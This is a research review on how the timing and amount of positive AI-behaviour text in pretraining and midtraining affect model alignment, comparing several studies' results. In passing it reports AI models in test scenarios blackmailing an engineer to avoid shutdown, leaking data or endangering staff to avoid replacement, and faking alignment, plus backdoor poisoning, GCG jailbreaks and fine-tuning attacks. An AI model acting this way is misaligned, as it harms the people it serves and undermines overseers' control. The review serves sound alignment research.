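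Zamba's developers found that raising the learning rate back to its maximum before the rapid decay worked better than continuing from the low rate at which pretraining ended. Bergsma and colleagues found that raising the rate too far can hurt. They took a 3.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had already fallen to zero and trained it on 18 billion more tokens, including 1.3 billion from a mix with extra mathematics. At each of three learning rates, placing that mix halfway through the new stage helped more than placing it at the end. At the highest rate, however, the final model was worse on held-out mathematics than the starting model. Inserting the same data about 97% of the way through the original pretraining run matched the best of these results without a restart.

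### A bridge to post-training

The analysis so far treats the end of base-model training as the end of the story, but post-training follows, and it can erode earlier learning too. Liu and colleagues argue that midtraining helps by moving the model closer to what post-training will ask of it. They derive an upper limit on how much the model forgets of its pretraining data:

forgetting ≤ −η × (sum of gradient alignments) + L × η × (remaining post-training error)

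The first term depends on whether the post-training updates agree or conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. The second grows with the distance the model still has to cover, so it is smaller if midtraining has already covered some of that distance. In this term, L describes how sharply the pretraining loss can curve.

The experiments used models of 70 million to one billion parameters, each trained on 128 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on a particular task. For the largest model, a midtraining mix with 20% code reduced the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. A mix with 12% mathematics did not help with Python but reduced the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. General instruction data had almost no effect on any of the tasks. The benefit depended on how closely the midtraining text resembled the later task, and it was largest when that task was very different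 from ordinary web text.

Mixing code or mathematics with general data also worked better than switching entirely to code or mathematics, both for the task and for retaining general knowledge. But the code runs differed in timing as well as mixture, since the mixed run introduced code after 12.6 billion tokens and the pure run switched to it after 83 billion.

Liu and colleagues separately varied when code was introduced into training and how heavily it was weighted. High weights worked when the code was introduced early, but lower weights were needed when it came late. Raising the weight could not make up for starting too late. They suggest that the model becomes less adaptable as training proceeds. Their runs used a cosine schedule, so part of the reason may be that the learning rate was already low by the time the late code was introduced.

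A lower loss before post-training does not guarantee a better assistant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models of one billion and eight billion parameters that kept a constant learning rate after warmup did better after supervised fine-tuning than models whose rate had decayed. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore choose the wrong learning rate schedule.

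### From mathematics to dispositions

These placement studies all scored models on mathematics, code, general knowledge or text prediction. None measured what behavior a model predicts from an AI, so the claim that positive AI text follows the same pattern is an assumption.

Comparing positive AI text with other training data is reasonable in some respects, because the learning rate scales every update whatever the text is about, and weight decay shrinks parameters whatever they encode. Positive AI text seen during the last few updates of a run will have little effect for the same reason that Llama 3's mathematics problems had little effect on the largest model.

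The alignment term is much less certain. Solved equations are obviously relevant to solving equations, but how a story about an honest AI affects the model's own choices may depend on whether the model already has a stable idea of what an AI assistant is. If it acquires that idea only gradually, the same story could have different effects at different stages, which the formula for c cannot predict. Forgetting may also differ. Ordinary web text contains little that would directly contradict a good disposition, whereas post-training directly changes the assistant's behaviour.

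The argument about noise applies least well to positive AI text. In the model that Zhu and colleagues analyse, high-quality data belongs at the end because it contains less random error. Developers add positive AI text for its content, and a synthetic story about a well-behaved AI may be no less noisy than the web page it replaces. In experiments with safety data, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the best time to start depended on the method used to generate the model's answers.

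## Adding the text from the start, in midtraining or at the very end

Tice and colleagues compared adding positive AI text throughout base-model training, during midtraining only, and only in a short run of continued pretraining after midtraining. The later they started adding it, the more it improved the base model. After post-training, the models given the text throughout or only at the very end did about equally well, and the midtraining-only model did clearly worse.

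### Three placements in one family of models

The model trained on positive text throughout is the one whose misalignment rate fell to 9%. The midtraining-only model started from the unfiltered model saved at the end of pretraining, and its only positive text was the 500 million tokens that the first model was given in midtraining. For the last placement, Tice and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered model on one billion more tokens, made up of the same 500 million tokens of positive text and 500 million tokens replayed from midtraining.

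The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions. The last two columns show the models after identical post-training, with either no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or one that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Placement of positive text | Positive tokens | Weight while present | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
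|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | About 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | About 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Continued pretraining only | 500 million | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The order was the same on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. Without a system prompt, the post-trained models' rates were 9.6% with the text added throughout, 21.6% with it added only in midtraining and 12.6% with it added in continued pretraining.

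The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to rank those two placements. The standard errors from prompt wording alone are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and there was only one training run for each. The evidence that midtraining alone does worst is stronger. Tice and colleagues tested all three placements on filtered and unfiltered data, with four system-prompt conditions and two sets of questions. The midtraining-only model had the highest misalignment rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and adding the text throughout gave a lower rate than adding it in continued pretraining in 14. These comparisons are far from independent because they come from only six models, but the order does not depend on a single prompt.

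Midtraining alone captured about 81% of the improvement from adding the text throughout training with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, but 49% without a system prompt and 39% on the textbook questions. The claim in the paper's introduction that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit is therefore right only in the first of these cases. Continued pretraining captured 85% or more in all three, so it is much better support for adding the text late.

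*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment, citing it as evidence that late placement is somewhat less effective. The paper added documents about compassion to an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it treats its results as a possible lower bound on what the documents could do if mixed in from the start. Both readings have some basis, because the ranking of placements changes between the base model and the assistant.

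The models trained on stories of misbehaving AI systems also changed more when the text came late. Their base misalignment rates were 50.8% with the text throughout, 67.2% with midtraining only and 73.5% with continued pretraining. After post-training without a system prompt, the two late models had rates of 44.6% and 45.7%, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model and 26.9% for the model trained on misaligned text throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, including the text from the start has an effect beyond increasing the amount of it.

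### Stage, dose and concentration

The timing, amount and weight of the added text varied together in these runs. The model given the text throughout training received it earlier than the others, but also received 11 times as much. The continued-pretraining model received its text later than the midtraining model, and at about 50 times the weight.

Each update used a batch of about 4.2 million tokens. At 1%, a batch held some 42,000 tokens of positive text, or 57 documents of average length. At 50%, it held about 2,800 positive documents, and the model made roughly 240 such updates in a row. The 0.9% could result from the smaller share of unrelated text in those updates, or from how little training followed them before the base model was tested.

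The text-throughout and midtraining-only runs used the same 500 million tokens in midtraining at the same weight, so the extra 5 billion tokens in pretraining probably explain most of the 11-point gap between them after post-training. Those tokens may have helped because they came early or because there were so many of them. The midtraining-only and continued-pretraining runs used the same amount of the text, so the 9-point gap between them comes from the text's position, its concentration or the extra training in continued pretraining. That extra training included a restart of the learning rate, which the unfiltered baseline did not have.

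If two placements spread the text over stretches of training of different lengths, they cannot match on both dose and weight. A clean test of timing therefore needs equal stretches at different points in the run. These six additional runs would separate most of the explanations:

| Where the positive text goes | Positive tokens | Weight there | What the run would isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 billion tokens of pretraining | 500 million | About 1% | Timing, compared with midtraining only |
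| One billion tokens halfway through pretraining | 500 million | 50% | Timing, compared with continued pretraining |
| Evenly over pretraining and midtraining | 500 million | About 0.1% | Spreading a fixed dose thinly |
| Midtraining only | 5.5 billion | About 10% | Delivering the full dose late |
| Pretraining only | 5 billion | About 1% | Whether early text lasts without a late reminder |
| Nowhere, with one billion tokens of replay after midtraining | 0 | 0 | The effect of the extra training itself |

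The most important missing experiment is a run that adds the positive AI text only in pretraining. Tice and colleagues' best post-trained model was trained on the text in both pretraining and midtraining, so its results don't show whether a model would keep the benefit of 5 billion early tokens after 50 billion tokens of midtraining without any such text.

Even this grid would not account for the learning rate, though keeping it constant across the stretches of training being compared would help. Each run would also need repeating with different random seeds. Most of the grid has not been run because four of the six runs change pretraining, which Tice and colleagues estimate costs up to $35,000 each time.

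### Safety data that starts after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues varied the starting point more systematically, though with a different kind of text. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. The safety data came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers and took three forms:

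- Rewritten web pages that kept the information in harmful documents but added an explanation of the danger.
- Conversations, based on the most harmful pages, in which a request for help meets a refusal and sometimes a safer alternative.
- Harmful pages with a special warning tag inserted at random, with a 5% chance at each token position.

One model received the safety data from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run, then switched to the mix with safety data. A control model trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering. The researchers also repeated the comparison without the warning tags.

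They generated answers in two ways. One was ordinary top-k sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most probable. The other, SafeBeam, uses the warning tag to steer the model away from text it recognizes as harmful. It develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next.

Sam and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. They tested the base models, then tested again after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and again after one pass of fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens a model's refusals. Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request.

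| Model or test | Safest start with top-k sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under top-k sampling. The starting time made the clearest difference after benign fine-tuning, where starting early preserved safety best. Starting early did little harm to helpfulness. It slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests under top-k sampling and slightly increased them under SafeBeam, where the answers the model did give were more helpful.

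The abstract of the first version, from January 2026, favored early starts in general. The revised abstract says that no single start time is best, which fits the table better. An early start is right for developers who plan to use the warning tag at inference. For ordinary sampling, some safe-only training beforehand seems to help.

The amount of safety data is a confound here too, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. If the mix stayed the same once it began, the 20% start supplied 80% as much safety data as the 0% start, and the 60% start supplied 40%. More data could therefore explain why the 0% start did better under SafeBeam, but not why the later starts did better under top-k sampling, since those models had less. That makes the advantage of a delayed start the more interesting finding, although the error bands come from repeated sampling of answers and don't measure how much results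 would vary between pretraining runs.

Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe documents using only a model's internal activations. The classifier did best on models that had seen the tagged data from the start. Without tags, starting early helped only slightly. This is the most direct evidence that early data produces different representations, but clearer representations did not always make a model safer. Under GCG attack with SafeBeam, the model that saw the data from the start was easier to break than those that began seeing it at 20% or 60%.

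Sam and colleagues' refusals and rewritten web pages teach a model to handle dangerous material from other people. They aren't positive AI text in the sense used by Tice and colleagues, which would include a story about an AI reporting its own mistake. Such a story concerns what the AI does when its own interests are at stake. The best point in training to start adding text may be the same for both kinds, but Sam and colleagues' results can't establish that.

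### The same reflections, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It trained models with the same amount of added text, placed either early or late. The text consisted of short first-person reflections, about 53 tokens each. To produce them, a language model read part of a web document, consulted a constitution (a written set of principles for the assistant), and wrote what a well-behaved assistant would think about the passage. The reflections were added to about 10% of documents. Half of these documents, by token count, were chosen for harmful content and the rest at random. The reflections totaled 2.7 billion tokens, or about 0.55% of the mix.

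In the early version, the documents included their reflections from the start of training. In the late version, the model first trained on the same documents without reflections, and the documents were then repeated in midtraining with the reflections added. To keep the comparison fair, the repeated documents served only as context and the model learned only from the reflections, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens. Another model trained on each reflection twice, once at each point.

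After identical post-training, the early model did better on values. The difference was clearest on two-choice dilemmas that the training data never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated and has to decide whether to report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky, misaligned option about 19 percentage points less often than the late model. The late model chose it about as often as a model that had seen no reflections. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model and the baselines put learning and creativity first.

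Models with reflections in midtraining, however, were the best at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Every model with reflections resisted them better than the baselines. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals the model then learns in post-training. So the best stage may depend on whether a developer mainly wants the model to refuse harmful requests or to make good choices of its own.

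The early advantage was considerably smaller in a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. On the dilemmas, it was only about 4 points. On the harder questions about the constitution, it was about 7 points, compared with 14 at the larger scale. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, particularly as parameters and training tokens grew together. But very small models may be a poor choice for filling in the grid above, because they might be too weak to show any benefit from early text.

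This experiment equalizes the dose but not the concentration, since the late model was trained on the same reflections in a much shorter stage. If concentration alone made text more effective, the late model should have benefited, but on the dilemmas it did not. The result also agrees with Tice and colleagues on the one comparison the two studies share, in which adding text throughout training worked better than adding it in midtraining once post-training was complete. Minder and colleagues did not test anything like giving the text 50% weight in the final billion tokens, so the strongest form of late insertion has not yet been compared with early insertion at an equal dose.

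This finding may not apply to positive AI text, for two reasons. First, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used answers written in the style of the same persona. With the original answers to the same prompts, it gained little. Tice and colleagues saw a benefit from early text without this matching, perhaps because their documents described "AI systems" and the test addressed the model as one. Second, the form of the text may matter. On questions about the constitution, smaller models trained on third-person reflections did hardly better than those trained without reflections, and most of Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI from the outside.

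### Whether early text is harder to undo

The usual argument for starting early is that later training builds on what the model has already learned. A disposition that is present while the model learns about medicine, business and war may become connected with all of them. Post-training covers far fewer situations, and a short training stage just before it may have only a shallow effect that further training can undo.

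Some evidence suggests that the benefit survives post-training better when the text is included throughout training. In Tice and colleagues' comparison, post-training without a system prompt raised the misalignment rate by 4 percentage points for the model with text throughout, 14 points for continued pretraining and 18 points for midtraining only. Part of this difference may arise because a model at 0.9% has little room to fall. But the midtraining-only model started just 3 points below the model with text throughout and ended 11 points above it.

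Minder and colleagues tested durability by training their finished assistants on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the models became worse on values, but those given reflections early kept their lead. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection against this. When the researchers repeated the chemistry training with 3,000 of the original safety examples mixed in, every model recovered most of what it had lost. A developer who controls the later training can therefore get much of the durability by mixing in earlier safety examples, at a far lower cost than a new pretraining run. Early text would be worth more when someone else does the later training, as with models whose parameters are public.

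When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, even the one trained with positive text throughout. However, in *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues substantially reduced the success of fine-tuning attacks on 1.7-billion-parameter models by inserting short safety reflections at regular intervals throughout the pretraining text. Their abstract compares the method with filtering and rewriting, but reports no test of the same reflections added late in training.

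The effect of text added late can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, worked with existing models of up to 110 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign ships by a fair-minded charter, mixed with an equal amount of replay. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. Baines and colleagues had no early version to compare, so the result doesn't show whether adding the charter earlier would have helped. Explicit examples of the opposite choice might have overridden early text just as easily.

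### The practical case for late text

The clearest advantage of adding the text late is lower cost. A midtraining-only model in the style of Tice and colleagues reuses an existing pretraining run, so it processes about a tenth of the tokens of a full run, including post-training. Continued pretraining plus post-training processes about 1%, which at their assumed prices costs a few hundred dollars for each new version instead of $35,000. Developers rarely get such documents right the first time, and they may well learn more from a hundred late-stage attempts than from a single attempt from the start.

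Late insertion is also the only option for a model that already exists, which is why nearly all the work on large models uses it. OpenAI, for example, added its documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning in a model similar to o4-mini, with no comparison version that received them earlier. The evidence for early text comes from models of 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters, while larger models have been tested only with late text. If the two groups of studies disagree, model size could explain the difference as easily as the stage at which the text was added.

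Text added late is also easier to revise. If a developer changes an assistant's principles after pretraining, they can rewrite the late corpus and run that stage again. The effects of early text remain in the model, including those of any mistakes in it, and a disposition that is hard to remove is a drawback if it is the wrong one.

Tice and colleagues give a reason for alignment pretraining in general that also bears on timing. Some researchers worry that a model may acquire a bad goal early in post-training, realize that it is being trained, and pretend to be aligned so that training doesn't change the goal. A model that enters post-training expecting itself to behave well might be less likely to do this. If so, the base model's misalignment rate matters in itself, which favors continued pretraining (0.9%) over including the text throughout (9.2%). The idea is untested, and models of this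 size are too weak to test it on.

Developers can also add the text at both points. Minder and colleagues' model trained this way was among the best on the constitution and the dilemmas, and it shared the midtraining model's stronger resistance to jailbreaks. But it was trained on every reflection twice, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from that of repetition.

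## How much text is needed

Nobody appears to have published a study of how the effect of positive AI text in pretraining changes with the amount used. To measure this, a developer would train several models that differed only in the amount of such text and give them all the same test. Tice and colleagues used a single weight, about 1%, whenever they added the text during pretraining, and most of the other pretraining experiments also fixed one amount in advance. The nearest evidence comes from work on existing models, where researchers can try many corpora with the compute needed for one pretraining run.

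### Stories and constitution documents for Claude

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to gaps in safety training. That training was nearly all conversations, so a model working as an agent with tools fell back on expectations about AI behavior it had learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

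The researchers tried to change those expectations with more text. They trained a base model on synthetic documents and then on a small, general set of chat transcripts, and compared it with one trained only on the transcripts. Their main tests were honeypots, scenarios that offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

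One early corpus held just 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The prompt used to generate the stories included the constitution but did not mention blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on the stories significantly lowered the misalignment rate on the honeypots.

Later corpora were much larger and more varied. For one, Claude listed about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents for each subtype, rewrote them and scored them for consistency with the constitution. The researchers also tried turning such documents into questions and answers in chat format, but the model learned the constitution better from the documents themselves.

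Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to these documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories averaged 2,500 tokens, and many narrated the AI's reasoning as it set a boundary or took criticism calmly in an ordinary difficult conversation. Because the stories added a new kind of content as well as more tokens, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text. The natural control would have been to add another 30 million tokens of constitution documents instead. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked.

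With the best large mix of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A corpus of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25% before any reinforcement learning. The rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens.

The models in that plot all had the same chat training afterwards, so differences in chat training cannot explain the trend. But the smaller corpora came from slightly different mixes and were not random samples of the larger ones. Kutasov and colleagues expect that this made no noticeable difference. That is plausible, but a team that tries many recipes has good reason to enlarge the ones that work, so the larger corpora may also have been better in quality. The plot is good evidence that Anthropic had not reached the point where more text stops helping, but weaker evidence of how much a developer would gain by doubling a particular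 corpus.

Some of their other experiments, which used chat transcripts rather than documents, show how much quality can matter. About 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an assistant passes up a honeypot very similar to the tests reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. Nobody has shown that documents are equally sensitive to quality, but token count alone is clearly a poor guide to a corpus's effect.

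### Documents that save demonstrations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of text fixed and varied the training that followed. A model spec, like a constitution, is a developer's description of how a model should behave. The method trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations, which are example conversations that follow the spec.

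The documents are useful because demonstrations often fit more than one motive. Li and colleagues illustrated this by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The reason was a liking for affordable things in the first copy's documents and pro-American values in the second's. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had less effect without the cheese conversations.

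In a more serious test, the model acted as a company's email agent. It discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this test explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each demonstration was a simple exchange of one question and one answer, very different from the test.

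Training on both documents and demonstrations cut the average misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, demonstrations with written reasoning cut the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. Adding the documents therefore helped Qwen2.5-32B much more than Qwen3-32B, which had already learned much of the desired behaviour from the demonstrations.

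Li and colleagues then kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every amount. On Qwen2.5, they matched the other models with about 40 times fewer demonstrations. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations contained no reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations contained reasoning. The largest number of demonstrations was only 64 times the smallest, so the experiment could hardly have detected a reduction much greater than 60-fold.

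On Qwen3 with reasoning, the advantage disappeared at the top of the range, where both versions had misalignment rates near zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the documents may add little once a model has had much reasoning-based post-training, although a harder test might show a difference between the two versions. These curves come from one training seed, whereas the headline results average four.

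This experiment measures the value of demonstrations with and without a fixed amount of documents, 41 million tokens. That amount made a difference, but 4 million tokens might have been enough too, and 400 million might have done more. The benefit of any amount also depends on the demonstrations that follow, so a developer with few good demonstrations has more to gain from documents than one with 80,000.

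Li and colleagues also varied the content while keeping the amount of text equal. They wrote three specs around the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that also explained the values behind them, and one that added many detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misalignment, including cases where models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of such cases was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules, and 2% with explanations.

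### One rulebook at doses from one million to one billion tokens

Baines and colleagues come closest to measuring how the effect varies with the amount of text. They repeated the ship-dispatch experiment described earlier with different amounts of charter text, always at a weight of 50%. The charter documents resemble positive AI text in form but cover only one small set of rules.

The table shows how often each model followed the charter when the charter conflicted with profit, after training on 8,192 assignments that fit both. The figures in brackets are for control models trained on general text instead of charter documents.

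| Tokens of charter text | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | – |
| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | 89% |

The controls contained nothing about the charter, yet their rates ranged from 18% to 29% for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 43% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Each cell had only one training run, so a difference of ten points may be noise. This makes the gains at 5 million tokens doubtful, but not those at 50 million. Going from 190 million to a billion tokens did not improve the largest model's rate. Rates above 90% were possible on this test, since models trained directly on charter-following choices reached 98%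 or 99%.

Baines and colleagues count the tokens presented to the model, so the larger doses may include repeated text. In a second experiment, about a fictional programming language, the largest model's dose was four times the size of the 50-million-token corpus.

The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect from training on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of documents. It was capable of the task, since it followed the charter at least 94% of the time after training on explicit examples, but it didn't apply the charter from the documents to the ambiguous assignments. A developer who tested a corpus only on a model of this size would have wrongly concluded that the text was useless.

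More text gave little protection against contrary examples. When 164 of the assignments favoured profit, the largest model followed the charter 17% of the time with a billion tokens of charter text, compared with 13% with 190 million.

The content of the documents also mattered. About half contained worked examples of the charter, and the rest only described it. Without the worked examples, 50 million tokens brought the 12-billion-parameter model to 37% instead of 65%. Five million tokens of the ordinary mix had reached 39%, so removing the examples had about the same effect as using a tenth as much text.

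The 50-million-token corpus covered 12 topics, including the seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a job. That is about 4 million tokens per topic. A constitution for a general assistant covers far more topics, so it would need a much larger corpus at the same rate. Kutasov and colleagues hope that less text will be enough, because if the documents give a clear picture of a whole character, training on some of its traits may bring out the others. Baines and colleagues found a partial effect of this kind. When the later examples demonstrated only five of the clauses, charter documents raised the largest model's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%, but raised the 27-billion-parameter model's only from 26% to 37%.

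### The doses side by side

The table lists the main doses from these experiments and earlier ones. A dash means the blog post describing the work gives no mixture weight.

| Study and type of text | Model | Stage | Unique tokens | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, scenario documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Pretraining and midtraining | About 5.5 billion | About 1% | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, or from 35% to 13% after post-training |
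| Tice and colleagues, scenario documents | 6.9 billion | Midtraining | 500 million | About 1% | From 45% to 6%, or from 35% to 24% after post-training |
| Tice and colleagues, scenario documents | 6.9 billion | Continued pretraining | 500 million | 50% | From 45% to 1%, or from 35% to 15% after post-training |
| Minder and colleagues, first-person reflections | 3 billion | Pretraining | 2.7 billion | 0.55% | About 19 points fewer misaligned choices than with the same text added late |
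| OpenAI, scenario documents | Similar to o4-mini | Midtraining | About 340 million | 100% | Better on similar questions, no clear difference on agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues, stories | Claude, size undisclosed | Between pretraining and chat training | 14 million | – | Significant fall in honeypot misalignment |
| Kutasov and colleagues, constitution documents and stories | Claude, size undisclosed | Between pretraining and chat training | Over 300 million | – | Blackmail fell from over 60% to 25% |
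| Li and colleagues, documents about a model spec | 32 billion | Before alignment fine-tuning | At most 41 million | – | With demonstrations, misalignment fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Baines and colleagues, charter documents | 12 billion | Midtraining | At most 50 million | 50% | Charter followed in 65% of conflicts, against 22% for the control |
| Baines and colleagues, charter documents | 110 billion | Midtraining | At most 190 million | 50% | 90%, against 37% for the control |

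The largest dose, 5.5 billion tokens, is almost 400 times the smallest, 14 million. The studies used different tests, so their results don't show that the smallest dose is as effective as the largest. The conditions also favored the small doses in some respects. They were added in a concentrated block late in training, to models that had finished pretraining and had already learned a great deal about AI systems. For the agent test, Li and colleagues started from models that had already been through instruction tuning. Tice and colleagues spread most of their text over pretraining.

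OpenAI's result shows that using more text does not guarantee a broader effect. Its researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour on their honeypots with 14 million tokens, about 1/24 as many, so the amount of text is unlikely to fully explain OpenAI's result. The two teams also used different documents, tests and models, and OpenAI's model went through extensive reasoning training before the evaluation.

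### Share or absolute count

Suppose a developer gets good results from 5 billion tokens of positive AI text in a run of 500 billion, and then plans a run of 6 trillion. If the effect depends on the text's share of the mix, the corpus has to grow to 60 billion tokens to stay at 1%. If it depends on the number of tokens, the original 5 billion are still enough, even though they now make up less than 0.1% of the mix. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, about $500 per billion tokens, the smaller corpus costs $2,500 and the larger one $30,000. Finding enough different things to write to fill 60 billion tokens would probably be harder than paying for them.

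Research on data poisoning suggests that the number of documents matters more than their share of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoor attacks, in which malicious documents in the training data teach a model a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data. The attacks needed a nearly constant number of documents, even though the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data.

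Research on learning facts suggests that a source's share of the training mix matters more than its total amount of text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns from a source changes abruptly as the source's share rises or the model gets larger. The threshold frequency follows a power law in model size.

A simplified argument shows why thresholds of this kind can arise. A model has limited capacity, C, to store what it learns. Suppose its error on general text falls with capacity as A × C^−α, where A and α are positive constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers that error by αA × C^−(α+1). If the same unit went to facts from a special source, it would lower the error on that source by k. With the source at weight w, storing the facts reduces the overall error more when

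w × k > (1 − w) × αA × C^−(α+1)

For a small w, the threshold is approximately

w* ≈ (αA / k) × C^−(α+1)

Until the facts reach this threshold weight, the model does better by using its capacity for general text than by storing them, and extra training at the same weight doesn't change that. Larger models have lower thresholds because they have already learned the most useful patterns in general text. If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower. A weight that is too low for a small model could therefore work in a large one.

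Count and share could both matter for positive AI text, at different points in training. To illustrate, let x be the probability that the model expects an AI to behave well. Suppose each token of positive text closes a small fraction a of the gap between x and 1, and each token about misbehaving AI removes a fraction b of x. If these two kinds of text have shares p and q of the mix, x eventually settles at

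x* = pa / (pa + qb)

Early in training, x is far from this level, and the upward push on it depends mainly on how many positive tokens the model has seen. After enough training, more of the same mix no longer changes x, which then depends on the balance between positive and negative text. Text unrelated to AI does not appear in the formula, although it can cause forgetting in a real model. Under this formula, the relevant quantity is positive text's share of the text about AI, which may be much higher than 1%.

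In experiments on AI text, the effect seems to depend on both the number of tokens and their weight. In Tice and colleagues' runs at a weight of about 1%, 5.5 billion tokens led to less misalignment after post-training than 500 million did. But 500 million tokens worked better at a weight of 50% than at 1%. Timing also differed in both comparisons, so other explanations are possible. Baines and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the number of tokens matters. With the weight fixed at 50%, the effect on the 12-billion-parameter model grew from nothing to more than 40 points as the amount rose from 1 million to 50 million tokens.

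### Why a disposition may follow neither pattern

Teaching a model a disposition, such as expecting AI systems to behave well, is likely to take far more documents than teaching it a backdoor. A backdoor is unusually easy to teach because the model only has to produce one behaviour in response to one cue. The cue can be a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so little in the rest of the corpus contradicts it. An expectation that AI systems behave well has to compete with every other description of AI in the corpus, and it has to apply in situations that none of the documents describe.

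Fact learning is also a poor guide to how much positive text is needed. A model has to store a person's date of birth as new information, but a base model can already describe both honest and treacherous AI systems. Positive text may only have to change which of these the model predicts it will be. That could take less text than teaching a new body of facts, which may partly explain why 14 million tokens of stories had any effect on Claude.

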